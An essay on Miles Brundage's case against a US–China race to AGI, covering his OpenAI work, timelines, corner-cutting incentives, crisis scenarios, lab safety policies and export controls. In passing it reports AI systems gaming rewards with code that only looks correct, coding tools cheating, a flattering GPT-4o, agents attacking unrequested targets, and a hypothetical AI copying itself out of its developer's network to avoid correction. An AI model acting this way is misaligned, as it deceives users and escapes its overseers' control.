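# Miles Brundage on US–China AI competition and the case against a race to AGI

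## Who Miles Brundage is and why he says the world is not ready for AGI

Miles Brundage is an AI policy researcher who advised OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, until October 2024. He criticizes the view that the United States should race China to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people at most economically valuable cognitive work. He thinks such a race makes accidents, misuse and war more likely. He wants the two countries to keep competing, but under shared safety standards, with each able to check that the other is following them.

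When he left OpenAI, Brundage said that neither the companies building advanced AI nor the societies around them are ready for it. His objection to racing is part of this broader claim.

### Six years at OpenAI

Brundage earned his doctorate at Arizona State University, in a program on the human and social dimensions of science and technology. His jobs before OpenAI included posts at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute and ARPA-E, an energy research agency within the US Department of Energy, according to *Miles Brundage* on the website of IFP, a think tank where he is a fellow. He joined OpenAI as a research scientist on its policy team, became Head of Policy Research and finished as Senior Advisor for AGI Readiness, advising the executives and the board. He says he spent "over six years" there, while Kahn (2026) says seven in *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute, calls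 for independent safety audits*.

His teams started OpenAI's external red teaming program, in which outsiders try to make a model misbehave before its release. They also led the work on the company's first several system cards, documents in which a developer reports how it tested a model and what problems it found. Much of their published work was about frontier AI, meaning the most capable systems at a given time and the few companies that build them.

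Brundage and his co-authors also wrote about compute, meaning the chips and data centers that train and run AI, and the amount of calculation they can do. They argued that compute gives governments an unusually good way to govern AI, because officials can detect it, measure it and deny it to others, and only a few firms make the most advanced chips. The United States already restricts China's access to compute through export controls, which limit the sale of advanced AI chips and of the machines that make them.

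### Why he left

In *Why I’m Leaving OpenAI and What I’m Doing Next*, a long question-and-answer post, Brundage wrote that OpenAI had become so prominent, and reviewed its staff's writing from so many angles, that he could no longer publish on everything that mattered to him. He thought some limits on publishing were reasonable in industry and had helped write several versions of OpenAI's own policy, but the limits had become too much for him. He also wanted to be less biased, and to be seen as less biased, since people rightly question policy ideas from someone with a financial stake in the company. He wanted time for problems that affect the whole industry, and he had already told OpenAI's leaders what he thought the company needed to do.

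OpenAI disbanded the AGI Readiness team when Brundage left. The team's economic researchers moved under the company's new chief economist, Ronnie Chatterji, and the rest joined other teams. Obsolete's *End of an Era*, an article in an AI newsletter, described his departure as another sign that the old OpenAI was dead. Fortune (2024) connected his complaint about publishing to an earlier dispute in which CEO Sam Altman rebuked board member Helen Toner for co-writing a safety paper that implicitly criticized the company.

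Brundage's own account is much friendlier. He called his role close to a dream job, advised most people who could work at OpenAI to do so, and said recent additions to its board were steps in the right direction. He was still an employee when he published the post, and he thanked Altman, among many others, for comments on earlier versions. A reader might discount some of the warmth for that reason, but the same circumstances make the post's blunt section on readiness more telling.

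Brundage had planned to start or join a nonprofit, and in 2025 he co-founded the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), which he launched publicly on January 15, 2026. In *The Launch of AVERI*, he describes it as a think tank working to make outside auditing of frontier AI companies effective and universal. He also writes regularly on his Substack, where his subjects in the first half of 2025 included the Chinese model DeepSeek R1 and the theft of AI systems.

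### What "not ready" means

Brundage said that "neither OpenAI nor any other frontier lab is ready" for AGI, and that the world is not ready either. He added that OpenAI's leaders would probably not find this controversial.

Brundage dislikes the term AGI, which he considers overloaded. It suggests a single threshold, but he expects capabilities to rise gradually, and his team had been working on a scheme of levels to replace it. He therefore uses "ready for AGI" as shorthand for "readiness to safely, securely, and beneficially develop, deploy, and govern increasingly capable AI systems." Companies are mainly responsible for developing and deploying these systems, and states for governing them, which includes regulating OpenAI and its competitors. A company could therefore be well prepared while the world remained unready, because no public body could tell whether the company's rivals were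 equally careful.

The definition sets no end point. A country that builds a very capable system first still has to manage the next one, and so does everyone else. The idea of a race to AGI therefore fits poorly with how Brundage expects the technology to develop, apart from the dangers he sees in racing.

He also distinguishes being ready now from being on track to be ready in time. He thinks whether companies and governments are on track depends on how safety culture develops inside the companies, how regulation changes their incentives, how fast capabilities grow and how hard safety turns out to be. He did not say whether they are on track, only that the remaining gaps were large enough to keep him in AI policy for the rest of his career.

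Brundage's claim is worded so carefully that it is hard to test, though easy to accept. He did not publish the list of gaps he had given OpenAI's executives and board, so readers mainly have to take his word about the company's readiness, though he was well placed to know. He was more specific about the world's readiness. He wanted Congress to fund the US AI Safety Institute, which studied the risks of AI, and the Bureau of Industry and Security, which was responsible for export controls. He thought the bureau was so short of staff and money that the government had little idea where advanced chips went after export.

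### From readiness to China

Brundage thinks the world is not ready partly because companies and governments will not give safety enough attention on their own. A company that takes a risk with AI gains the profit, while much of the harm would fall on other people. Regulation can narrow that gap. Brundage grants that commercial incentives encourage some kinds of safety, since customers dislike products that fail, but he does not trust those incentives to cover risks that are new, diffuse, or unlikely but very large.

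Distrust makes the problem worse. Suppose two developers would each prefer to test their systems thoroughly if the other did the same, but neither can see what the other is doing. Each has a reason to skip tests if it suspects that the other is skipping them to gain an advantage, or will do so later whatever it promises now. Brundage calls this corner-cutting, which means spending less time or effort on safety and security than one otherwise would to keep up with a rival or beat it. The remedy he seeks is verification, a way for one party to prove that it is meeting a standard without revealing its secrets.

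The same reasoning applies to countries. They also compete, hide their work and doubt each other's promises, and Brundage points out that the difficulty of proving compliance without exposing sensitive information has long been a major barrier to arms control. A government can regulate companies within its borders by passing laws and sending inspectors, but no authority has that power over the United States and China.

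This is why Brundage discussed foreign policy in the post on his departure. He wrote that the world lacked many of the AI policy ideas it needed, and that existing proposals were worst on international competition. He called some of them "especially bad," giving as his example the advice to race a competing country as quickly as possible. He found others too vague to judge, such as a "CERN for AI," named after the physics laboratory near Geneva that many countries run together.

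Brundage objects to what he calls a zero-sum mentality in the racing proposal. In a zero-sum race, any gain by one country is an equal loss to the other, so each must go as fast as it can. He thinks treating AI this way encourages corner-cutting and raises the risk of an attack on Taiwan, which is central to making AI chips. He wanted researchers, companies and officials to find ways to show other countries that Western AI did not threaten their safety or the stability of their governments.

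Brundage thought it very likely that Western countries would stay substantially ahead of China. But he also thought autocratic countries had enough computing hardware, and enough room to improve their algorithms, to build very sophisticated systems anyway, so he concluded that cooperation would be essential. He knew many people would find this naive. In October 2024 he had no worked-out alternative to offer them, and his open questions included what countries should do if a treaty on AI is possible and what they should do if it is not.

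### Why he thinks time is short

Brundage's alarm about the lack of readiness depends on his forecast of when AGI will arrive. The same lack would be unremarkable if AGI were fifty years away. He had once told effective altruists, whose movement takes a close interest in AI timelines, that forecasting was not necessarily the best use of their time, because many policies make sense whenever AGI arrives. By 2024 he had changed his mind, because he thought most policymakers would not act unless they believed the matter was urgent. He cited the many warnings about pandemics that went unheeded before COVID.

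In December 2024, OpenAI announced o3, a model that works through problems at length before answering. The same day, Brundage wrote in *Time's Up for AI Policy* that AI exceeding human performance in nearly every cognitive domain was almost certain to arrive within a few years. Language models first learn to predict text from the internet, picking up facts, grammar and some reasoning. Developers then train them by trial and error on real tasks. With enough trials, he argued, a model can outperform people at any task with a well-defined measure of success. He said that developers had barely begun to scale up this later stage, that larger data centers were coming, that AI was starting to automate AI research itself, and that none of this required a new scientific idea. Brundage admitted that he had no airtight proof, but he said the companies held no secret evidence either and outsiders could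 see the trend for themselves.

Brundage wrote that by the end of 2025, the United States needed comprehensive AI regulation and far more technical expertise in government, companies needed a much better safety culture, and countries needed to make significant progress on rules for military AI.

Brundage made his most precise forecasts in his chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, September 2025), a collection of papers from the research organization RAND and the University of Pennsylvania. He predicted that by the end of 2027 computers would do almost every economically valuable computer-based task better and more cheaply than people, unless someone made a significant effort to prevent it. He took no position on robots. He also distinguished what AI can do from what people will use it for, and expected some demand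 for human involvement to last long after 2027. He thought AI would "likely" be superhuman in almost all aspects of coding and mathematics by the end of 2025.

That shorter forecast seems to have missed its date. Brundage's comparison in the chapter is with AlphaGo, the program that surpassed the best human players of the board game Go, and at least one close observer did not think AI was near that level in mathematics. In mid-January 2026, Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* still predicted that AI would be unable to get a paper into a top mathematics journal that year. Coding also fell short of some expectations. AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* found surprisingly slow progress on a standard test of fixing real software bugs, compared with *AI 2027*, the group's own scenario of very rapid AI development. Elon Musk had said that AI would probably be smarter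 than any single human in 2025, a prediction that *2025 in AI predictions* marks as mostly false.

Then in 2026 forecasters began to underestimate AI progress instead. By early March, the January forecast for software in Planned Obsolescence looked clearly too cautious. By the summer AI had proved dozens of theorems, and the prediction about mathematics journals was in doubt. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* reported that AI could often complete enormous software engineering projects if the results were easy to check. As of December 2026, Brundage's predictions about coding and mathematics were right about the direction but about a year too early.

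The forecast for 2027 is harder to meet because it covers nearly everything people do at a computer. Coding and mathematics are unusually well suited to training by trial and error, since a program runs or fails and a checker can confirm a proof. Managing a supplier or running an office has no such clear test of success. 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026* (2026) treats the gap between easily checked work and messier work as one of the four biggest unresolved questions in forecasting AGI. It also describes experiments that try to measure the gap, including a real cafe and a real shop managed by AI.

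Other forecasters who expect fast progress are less confident than Brundage about the date. The Redwood author doubled an earlier estimate but still gave a little under a 30% chance that AI research and development would be fully automated by the end of 2028, which is a year after Brundage's date and covers only one kind of computer-based work. The *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* (2026) found events moving at about 70% to 90% of the speed in *AI 2027*, up from roughly 65% in the AI Futures Project's earlier grading. Even with this faster pace, the end of 2027 remains an aggressive date for a claim as broad as Brundage's.

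His argument would still hold after a delay of a few years, since he says many of the policies he wants do not depend on the exact date. A delay would give governments longer to prepare, but they had used little of the time he first gave them. In January 2026, just after his deadline, Kahn reported that the United States still had no federal regulation of AI and that President Trump had signed an order meant to crack down on states that passed their own.

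## Why Brundage thinks a zero-sum race is dangerous

Brundage makes his fullest case against racing in "Unbridled AI Competition Invites Disaster," his chapter in the RAND and University of Pennsylvania collection by Kreps and colleagues. He argues there that corner-cutting will do more damage as AI becomes more capable and governments use it for national security. He says competition in AI has many benefits, but he objects to competition without any agreed minimum level of safety.

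### Why rivals cut corners

Brundage starts with how developers build AI. They train it on far more data than people could carefully review, and researchers struggle to explain what happens inside the resulting systems. In trial-and-error training, a system learns whatever earns the reward, which may not be what its developers wanted. For example, coding systems sometimes produce code that looks like a working solution but doesn't solve the problem.

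Brundage says the best reason to think an AI system is safe has so far been that it is not capable enough to do much harm. As capabilities rise, safety will depend instead on precautions, which take time that a developer could spend getting ahead.

The table shows the problem for two developers, A and B. The numbers are purely illustrative. Higher is better, and A's result comes first.

| | B tests fully | B cuts corners |
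|---|---|---|
| **A tests fully** | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| **A cuts corners** | 3, 0 | 2, 2 |

Both developers do best if both test fully, but a developer gets nothing if it tests and its rival doesn't. If A thinks B will test with probability p, testing is worth 4p to A on average, and cutting corners is worth 3p + 2(1 − p), or p + 2. Testing is better only if p is above two-thirds. If each developer thinks the other is 60% likely to test, both will cut corners and get 2 instead of the 4 they would each get if both tested.

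Proof that the other side is testing would solve this problem, which is why Brundage cares so much about verification. But suppose that cutting corners while the rival tests is worth 5 instead of 3. Each developer then does better by cutting corners whatever the rival does, so both will do it even if each can verify exactly what the other is doing, unless someone penalizes them. A government that thinks the winner takes everything is in this position. This may be why Brundage warned against fostering a zero-sum mentality, as well as against racing, when he left OpenAI.

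Brundage assumes that private companies will keep leading AI development, with growing government support, and that governments will use more of the companies' technology for national security. Slow procurement and a preference for human control may delay this. He expects competition to weaken that caution, because each country will fear that others are being less careful. Weapons could then have flaws caused by the same kinds of mistakes that now affect chatbots.

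### Four kinds of crisis

Brundage expects this pressure to make four kinds of crisis more likely. One is a "flash war," named after the stock market's "flash crash" of 2010. In a flash war, one country's automated system mistakes a move for an attack and responds, the other's responds in turn, and the fighting escalates before any leader understands what is happening. Hotlines might be too slow to stop it, and Brundage saw little public evidence that governments had prepared.

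Karl Mueller, another contributor to the collection, assumes that wars do not start by accident and thinks the historical evidence for this is strong. Brundage answers that leaders in past crises always had at least a little time to talk and think, and that automation could take that time away. This is reasonable, but it means he has no past example to help judge how likely a flash war is.

Another possibility is a preemptive war, in which one state attacks to stop another from gaining AI it considers an intolerable threat, such as a system that could disable its nuclear weapons. Brundage notes that the Cold War became fairly stable only after years of diplomacy and thinking about deterrence, whereas AI could change the strategic situation within weeks or months. Mueller again gives a reason for doubt, which is that China's leaders might be content to let the United States build AGI first,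 then copy it and put it to better use, in which case attacking American AI projects would be counterproductive.

Brundage also fears that terrorists or criminals will use AI to make a biological weapon or carry out a huge cyberattack. Such groups have usually lacked the necessary experts and laboratories, and AI could replace some of both. A model could be good enough for this without being the best, and he expects such models to spread faster than effective safeguards.

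The last crisis on his list is a loss of control, in which AI acts against people's intentions and they can no longer correct it or shut it down. Brundage says it is getting easier to build systems that can tell what people want, but harder to make sure the systems act on it. Even a system with a harmless goal, such as advancing mathematics, might copy itself out of its developer's network so that nobody could interfere.

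Of these crises, the two kinds of war require hostile states, but a terrorist attack or a loss of control could result from one company's carelessness, even if it had no foreign rival. Competition could still make these last two more likely by shortening tests and leaving models easier to steal, though Brundage does not estimate by how much. The risk of terrorism also depends on how freely developers publish their models, which they could do without a race.

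### Taiwan and a threatened Beijing

Brundage's most specific warning about China concerns how its leaders might react if the United States used AI mainly to seek military supremacy and political influence abroad, for instance by stirring up dissent inside China. In *America First Meets Safety First* (2025), he and Grace Werner write that the Chinese Communist Party might then see American AI as a threat to its survival. The Party might respond by speeding up plans to invade Taiwan, attacking other weak points in the chip supply chain or merging China's AI companies into a single national champion.

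American companies such as Nvidia depend on TSMC, a Taiwanese manufacturer, for most of their advanced chips. A war over Taiwan would badly damage American AI, while export controls already keep many of those chips from China. An invasion would still be extremely dangerous for China, so it makes sense only if China's leaders think they have a great deal to lose by waiting.

Beijing could also respond without violence. Brundage and Werner think it could rush to build a data center using 5 or 10 gigawatts much faster than the United States could. That is roughly the output of five or ten large nuclear reactors. If Washington starts a race to stay ahead, it might push China to use one of its main strengths, building energy infrastructure quickly.

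The warning depends on China's leaders seeing AI as a threat to their rule, and in April 2025 its authors did not think they did "quite yet." They gave no evidence that this was about to change. But the consequences of being wrong would be very serious, and they think the United States could lower the risk by making clear that it does not intend to use AI to undermine the Chinese government.

### Whether competition is the cause

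Brundage says companies already cut corners because of competition, and the best evidence for this is in their own safety policies. In his chapter, he pointed out that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had each said they might relax their safeguards if others did. The current policies still make safety depend partly on what rivals do.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, published in April 2025, allows the company to lower its safeguards if it confirms that another developer has released a similarly dangerous system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first judge that doing so would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the change and remain more protective than the other developer. Critics objected to this clause at the time, Fortune (2025) reported. In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) described the framework as still the foundation of its approach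 to the most serious risks.

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) allows the company to consider what other public models can do and how well their developers protect them. Google DeepMind reasons that releasing a model probably adds little risk if equally capable models with few safeguards are already available. This is partly reasonable, since a safeguard achieves little if an attacker can use a competitor's product instead. But it also allows the least careful company to lower the standard for everyone else, which is what Brundage fears.

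Anthropic made the clearest change. In February 2026 it dropped its pledge to stop training a model that crossed certain thresholds unless it could be certain the model would be safe. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes an executive who saw no sense in unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead." Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) attributes the change to "a collective action problem." The company now promises to delay a highly capable model until it is safe enough, but only if the company has clear evidence of a significant lead, or strong evidence that every competitor at that level has strong safety measures. When rivals are close behind and nobody is sure how careful they are, which is the situation that most worries Brundage, Anthropic promises only to "strongly consider" a pause.

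Competition therefore changed what Anthropic was willing to promise, but there is less evidence that it has made the company less careful in practice. Anthropic says the situation it is preparing for has not yet arisen, and *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research organization GovAI, stresses that the company did not lower any existing safeguards. Anthropic (2026) also gave reasons other than competition. Its tests often could not show whether a model had crossed a threshold, American politics had turned against regulation, and a company acting alone might be unable to meet the strictest requirements.

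Brundage's other evidence fits his explanation but does not prove it. He notes that outsiders often get only days or weeks to test a model before release, while two years earlier companies sometimes held models back for many months. The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities* mentions similar reports about OpenAI's safety reviews. Brundage accepts that better procedures explain some of the change, but argues that if they explained all of it, companies would fix more of the known problems before release. But OpenAI had to withdraw a version of GPT-4o that flattered users and agreed with them too readily, and people kept reporting that coding tools, including Anthropic's Claude Code, cheated on problems.

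This inference is weak. A flaw can survive testing because nobody knows how to fix it, and Brundage himself says reliable control is an unsolved problem. He does not count the flaws companies found and fixed in either period. OpenAI also expects to reuse many safeguards from one release to the next, which could shorten testing without making it less careful. The flattering version of GPT-4o shows OpenAI released a model it should not have, but a company without rivals could have made the same mistake.

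The evidence on theft has a similar problem. Brundage cites RAND's finding that leading AI companies were years away from reliably stopping sophisticated state attackers, though some of them expected to build extremely capable systems within months or years. He also notes that hackers reportedly broke into OpenAI in 2023. But RAND judged the highest level of security "currently not possible," in words Anthropic quotes, and expected companies to need help from national security agencies to reach it. Companies are therefore not cutting corners merely because they lack this protection, but competition makes it more tempting to build dangerous systems before it exists.

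A smaller decision by Anthropic is more suspicious. On May 14, 2025, eight days before it announced stronger protections for its models, the company narrowed its security standard for them so that it no longer covered sophisticated insiders or any insider working for a foreign state. Anthropic says the risks came mainly from many users getting around safeguards, not from a few employees stealing a model. This may be correct, but the timing is what one would expect if the company had changed a standard it was struggling to meet.

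Almost all of this evidence concerns rivalry among American companies, which would exist without China. The closest thing to evidence about the national race is Anthropic's observation that policymakers had come to prioritize AI competitiveness and economic growth, while safety discussions had made little progress at the federal level. Brundage plausibly extends the argument from companies to countries, but he has much less evidence for doing so.

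### Examples of restraint in 2026

Companies sometimes hold back despite competition. In April 2026, Anthropic gave only selected organizations access to Claude Mythos Preview because it was much better at hacking than earlier models. Anthropic wanted those organizations to use it to secure their software.

Anthropic gave up sales by doing this, but a company with an unusually capable model is in the best position to wait. The wait was also short. On June 9, Anthropic announced in *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* that it was releasing a model of the same class to the public, with safeguards that sent some requests to a weaker model.

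In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), OpenAI disclosed a similar risk. It could not rule out critical hacking abilities in Astra, an upcoming model, and said so the day after reaching that conclusion. Rivals learn something about each other's systems from disclosures like this, and Brundage thinks such information is part of what is missing.

These examples show that competition does not always force companies to cut corners, but Brundage says only that corner-cutting is "tempting and common by default." Commercial incentives may also favor caution about hacking, since a company could quickly lose customers if hackers used its model to attack them. Better evidence against him would be a company holding back over a more distant or uncertain danger while a rival was close behind.

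### Kreps's case for moving faster

Sarah Kreps, a political scientist at Cornell, argues in the same collection that a long, confusing approach to AGI would be more dangerous than a fast and visible one. She starts from the security dilemma. When a state cannot tell whether a rival's new capability is for defense or attack, it assumes the worst and builds up its own forces, which frightens the rival. Kreps blames this uncertainty for repeated crises between the United States and the Soviet Union from 1945 to 1962.

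Kreps thinks AI makes the dilemma worse because much of the progress is hidden in code, data and private data centers, while missiles can be counted. The longer this period lasts, the more chances governments have to misjudge each other. AGI itself might then help, because governments could use it to simulate how a blockade or sanctions might lead to escalation. If rivals reached similar forecasts, they would be less likely to misread each other. She therefore concludes that moving "quickly but thoughtfully" might be safer than moving slowly.

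Her argument depends on speed and visibility. She assumes that governments and companies can see enough of each other's test results and computing power to follow their progress. She admits that a country that reveals its work could lose out to one that does not. Brundage can reply that a race makes this problem worse, because countries trying to win have more reason to hide their work. A fast race would also leave less time to develop the kinds of ideas and diplomatic contacts that eventually made the Cold War more stable.

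The two also disagree about timing. Kreps expects full AGI in 15 to 30 years, so she sees a long period of uncertainty that faster progress could shorten. Brundage expects most of the change within a few years and does not think of AGI as a single threshold. On his view, faster progress would save little time, and each new system will bring new uncertainty. But Kreps is right that countries could spend longer in the situation she fears if they slowed down without being able to check on each other. Her argument supports visibility between countries, which Brundage also wants, more than it supports speed.

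### Fearon's case that deterrence will hold

James Fearon, a political scientist at Stanford, questions whether AGI would bring the military advantage that makes a race seem necessary. In his chapter of the collection, he argues that countries with nuclear weapons will still be able to deter an invasion by an enemy with AGI. AGI would change this only if it let a country destroy all of an enemy's nuclear weapons in a surprise attack or block nearly every weapon fired in return.

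Fearon thinks both are unlikely. To carry out a surprise attack, a country would have to find and destroy submarines, mobile launchers, bombers and hidden weapons at almost the same time. Thousands of steps would have to work, with no realistic way to test the whole plan in advance. The defender could add decoys and disconnect its command systems from outside networks. Even a perfect missile shield would not stop a country from smuggling a bomb into an enemy city or hiding one near an enemy port.

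Economic growth would not solve the problem either. North Korea's economy is tiny compared with those of the United States and China, but its nuclear weapons make it quite secure against invasion. Fearon concludes that a country has less reason to race for AGI, or to attack a rival that may get it first, than many people assume.

If Fearon is right, the military case for racing is weaker, which helps Brundage's argument, but there is also less reason to expect a preemptive war, which hurts it. Fearon worries most that AGI will help individuals and small groups make weapons of mass destruction, which supports Brundage's fear of terrorist attacks. Fearon takes no position on AI systems that act on their own.

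Brundage's best reply is that leaders act on what they believe, so a government might attack because it wrongly thought a rival was about to neutralize its nuclear weapons. Fearon doubts that many leaders would risk a planned first strike on such a belief, but he accepts that mutual fear could make a serious crisis more dangerous. He also thinks rapid progress toward AGI could lead to more panicked decisions.

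Nuclear deterrence may also protect Taiwan less than it protects the United States or China. Fearon thinks that if China got AGI first, better targeting could help it disable American forces in the region early in an attack on the island. He guesses that AGI would help defenders more than attackers once several countries had it. Before then, Taiwan could be in danger even if neither China nor the United States could safely invade the other.

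## The case for staying ahead of China, and Brundage's answer

Fearon doubts that getting AGI first would bring a decisive military advantage. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, thinks it could, and that access to chips will determine which countries have AGI. In *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, published in January 2025, he wrote that AI smarter than almost all people at almost everything would most likely arrive in 2026 or 2027, and that building it would take millions of chips and cost at least tens of billions of dollars. He was certain that American companies would have the chips, and thought China would get them too unless the United States enforced its export controls well.

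### Amodei's two worlds

If China gets the chips, Amodei expects a bipolar world, in which both countries have very powerful AI. He does not expect this balance to be stable, because even with equal AI, China could direct more of its talent and money to military uses, and it has a larger industrial base. If China does not get the chips, he expects a unipolar world for at least a while, in which only the United States and its allies have such systems. Amodei admits that this might not last, but AI can help build better AI, so a temporary lead might become a lasting one. He says that he wants China to share in the medical and scientific benefits of AI, and that his aim is to prevent it from gaining military dominance.

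Amodei argued that export controls can work even if China smuggles some chips. DeepSeek, the Chinese company behind R1, reportedly had about 50,000 of Nvidia's Hopper chips, worth roughly $1 billion. Amodei thought some were probably smuggled, while others were bought before the United States banned them or were still legal to buy. He said the controls were not designed to stop a few tens of thousands of chips, and that smugglers can hide $1 billion of trade but would find it much harder to hide $100 billion.

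Anthropic has kept to this position. Chhabra (2025) testified for the company before a Senate committee that access to chips and chipmaking tools was the most significant factor under American control that could let China close the gap. A month later, Amodei wrote that China was several years behind in producing frontier chips in quantity, and that the critical period for AI would very likely fall within those years (quoted in SiliconANGLE, 2026).

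Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made an earlier version of the case in *Situational Awareness* (2024). He argued that AI far more capable than people would give its owner a decisive military advantage, and that a lead of a year or two, unlike one of a month or two, would leave time to get safety right. In his chapter for Kreps and colleagues, Fearon rejects the comparison between AGI and nuclear weapons and cites Aschenbrenner's work as an example of it.

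### How a lead could buy time for safety

The most direct challenge to Brundage is the argument that a lead remedies corner-cutting on safety. On this view, a developer with rivals close behind is afraid to stop and test, and a large lead would give it time to do so.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) called for companies to improve their models more slowly, for two reasons. AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, because it was increasingly helping to build its successors. And in an incident involving OpenAI and the AI company Hugging Face, a swarm of AI agents had attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack. Amodei thought an extra year or two before models reached critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk, if developers used the time to make AI act more reliably as people intend.

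But as Bauschard (2026) explains in *The Race to What?*, Amodei thinks companies in democracies can slow down only by as much as they lead Chinese projects. If they slowed down more, China would move ahead. Chinese developers would then take the risks that American companies were trying to avoid, and if nothing went wrong, China could dominate democracies militarily, for example with AI-driven drones.

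An example shows where the limit comes from. Suppose American developers are eight months ahead and drop to half speed, while Chinese developers continue at full speed. China catches up after 16 months. In that time the Americans make eight months' worth of progress, so they gain eight months for safety work, equal to their original lead. Now suppose export controls hold China to three-quarters of its former speed. China then takes 32 months to catch up, and the Americans gain 16. The controls double the time gained for safety work without requiring China's agreement.

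The calculation may understate the benefit, because Chinese developers learn a lot from American ones and may slow down if the Americans do.

However, a country's lead improves safety only if its companies use the extra time for safety work. Most of the evidence of corner-cutting concerns American companies competing with each other, and a lead over China does not ease that competition. Amodei therefore proposes that companies in democracies agree on common safety standards and limits on the pace of progress. He says some of this coordination is legally difficult and needs government support.

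The last step in Amodei's plan is coordination with China, which he described in November in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) as working with China on AI safety while "holding the line on export controls." China's government objects to this combination. *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026) reports that Amodei's September essay asked Washington to stop selling China powerful AI chips and chipmaking equipment, and to crack down on smuggling and on Chinese use of data centers abroad. China's commerce ministry called the essay further proof that the United States was pursuing "technological hegemony." Xiang Ligang, a Chinese technology commentator, complained that Amodei accepted the eventual need for cooperation while openly trying to widen the American lead. Another Chinese researcher pointed out that Anthropic competes with Chinese models.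 That is a reason to examine Amodei's argument carefully, but it does not make the argument wrong.

Beijing's hostility is a real cost of Amodei's strategy. Brundage has to pay some of it as well, since he also supports export controls.

### Why Brundage expects a multipolar world

Brundage doesn't think a unipolar outcome is achievable. In his article with Werner, he argues that the past decade has shown that powerful AI requires scale and skilled researchers. China has more than enough skilled engineers. It lacks scale, but the United States cannot forever keep it from acquiring more computing power. Brundage and Werner conclude that export controls have slowed China's progress but are "only postponing the inevitable," a world in which China has very powerful AI even if American AI is still better.

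In his RAND chapter, Brundage adds that other countries will by default not fall far behind, because security at frontier companies is weak. Those countries will be limited mainly by how much computing power they have to adapt and run the models they steal. Chips outside China also count. Brundage cites a Wall Street Journal report that Chinese companies had flown suitcases of hard drives abroad to get around the limits on chips at home.

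Brundage and Werner also appeal to scaling laws, which describe how a model's performance improves with the resources used to train it. Ten times as much computing power produces much less than ten times the performance. In Amodei's own illustration, a model costing $1 million to train solves 20% of important coding tasks, one costing $10 million solves 40%, and one costing $100 million solves 60%. He also guesses that better methods cut the cost of reaching any given level by about three quarters each year. Together, those assumptions give the following costs.

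| Coding tasks solved | Cost today | Cost in one year | Cost in two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | $1 million | $250,000 | about $60,000 |
| 40% | $10 million | $2.5 million | about $600,000 |
| 60% | $100 million | $25 million | about $6 million |

A country that can spend $100 million gets the 60% model today. A country with $10 million waits about 20 months, and one with $1 million waits about 40. Raising the leader's spending advantage from tenfold to a hundredfold therefore only doubles the delay. This supports Brundage's claim that China will get very powerful AI eventually, as long as Chinese developers learn the better methods too.

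But the same figures do not show China catching up. The leader keeps spending too, and a country with a tenth of its budget stays 20 percentage points behind until the leader runs out of tasks to solve on the test. Brundage and Werner predict only that China will be powerful, which it could be while still behind.

Strategic advantage can also keep growing even when returns on a test diminish. If a cyberattack has ten steps that must all succeed, a model that completes each step 60% of the time pulls off the whole attack about 0.6% of the time. At 80% per step, it succeeds about 11% of the time, nearly 18 times as often. Amodei says that another tenfold increase in spending might be the difference between an undergraduate and someone with a PhD. The AI newsletter Interconnects makes a similar point about commerce, observing that open models are always catching up because the best closed models,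 which developers do not let others download, keep becoming able to do more valuable tasks.

This disagreement depends even more on timing. "Postponing the inevitable" is a weak objection if the delay covers the years that decide the outcome. Amodei thinks it does, and Brundage's own forecast for the end of 2027 supports his view. If that forecast is even roughly right, a delay of two or three years could be extremely valuable.

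Brundage can reply that no single system will settle the contest, because he expects capabilities to rise gradually and each new system to need managing. On that view, a country that used its two years to get ahead would still face a powerful China afterward, and probably a more frightened one. This reply is much weaker if AI that improves AI turns a small lead into a large one. Amodei wrote in September 2026 that such self-improvement was starting to happen across the industry, but even if he is right, it may not widen the gap. Chinese developers can also use AI for research, though they have fewer chips to run it on.

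### Brundage's support for export controls

Brundage supports export controls, even though he believes China will get powerful AI anyway. When he left OpenAI, he wanted Congress to give more money to the agency that enforces them, and in January 2025 he defended them on ChinaTalk, a newsletter and podcast about China and technology.

DeepSeek had just released R1, about two months after OpenAI's similar model o1. Many commentators concluded that the export controls had failed, because DeepSeek had apparently achieved so much with so little computing power. Brundage disagreed. He argued that R1 was an early example of a new way of training models to reason, and that early progress with a new method takes little computing power but later progress would need more chips. DeepSeek's chief executive had said that the bans on advanced chips were the company's problem and that money never had been.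 Brundage also asked why, if having fewer chips was an advantage, nobody proposed taking chips away from American companies.

Brundage granted that the export controls had probably pushed DeepSeek to become efficient sooner. But he argued that "imperfect is not the same as counterproductive," and he worried that companies like Nvidia would cite R1 to argue for relaxing them.

Brundage also said that even if two countries had exactly the same model, the one with more chips could run more copies of it. That country could work on cybersecurity and cancer at the same time, or make thousands of attempts at a hard problem and choose the best. He compared this to having many Einsteins instead of one. Several countries could therefore have equally good models and still be very unequal, and chip controls could keep them that way for some time. This point fits awkwardly with his case against a unipolar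 world.

Brundage and Amodei agree on most of the facts about DeepSeek. Amodei also thought R1 came at an unusual moment when several companies could make good reasoning models cheaply, and he estimated that DeepSeek's earlier V3 model was close to American models seven to ten months older. They differ over the purpose of chip export controls. Amodei wants to keep China from getting millions of chips. Brundage said the United States had good reasons to slow Chinese AI, but should also let China grow its economy and use AI for beneficial purposes. He preferred controls that would allow civilian uses and block military ones. This would require more staff at the Commerce Department and perhaps trackers on chips. Without them, he thought the government had to choose between selling freely and cutting China off.

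That policy is more moderate than Amodei's but harder to carry out. The same chips can train a medical model or a military one, and Brundage thought the department could barely update its rules when Nvidia released a new chip. He later suggested making access to chips a reward for following shared safety standards.

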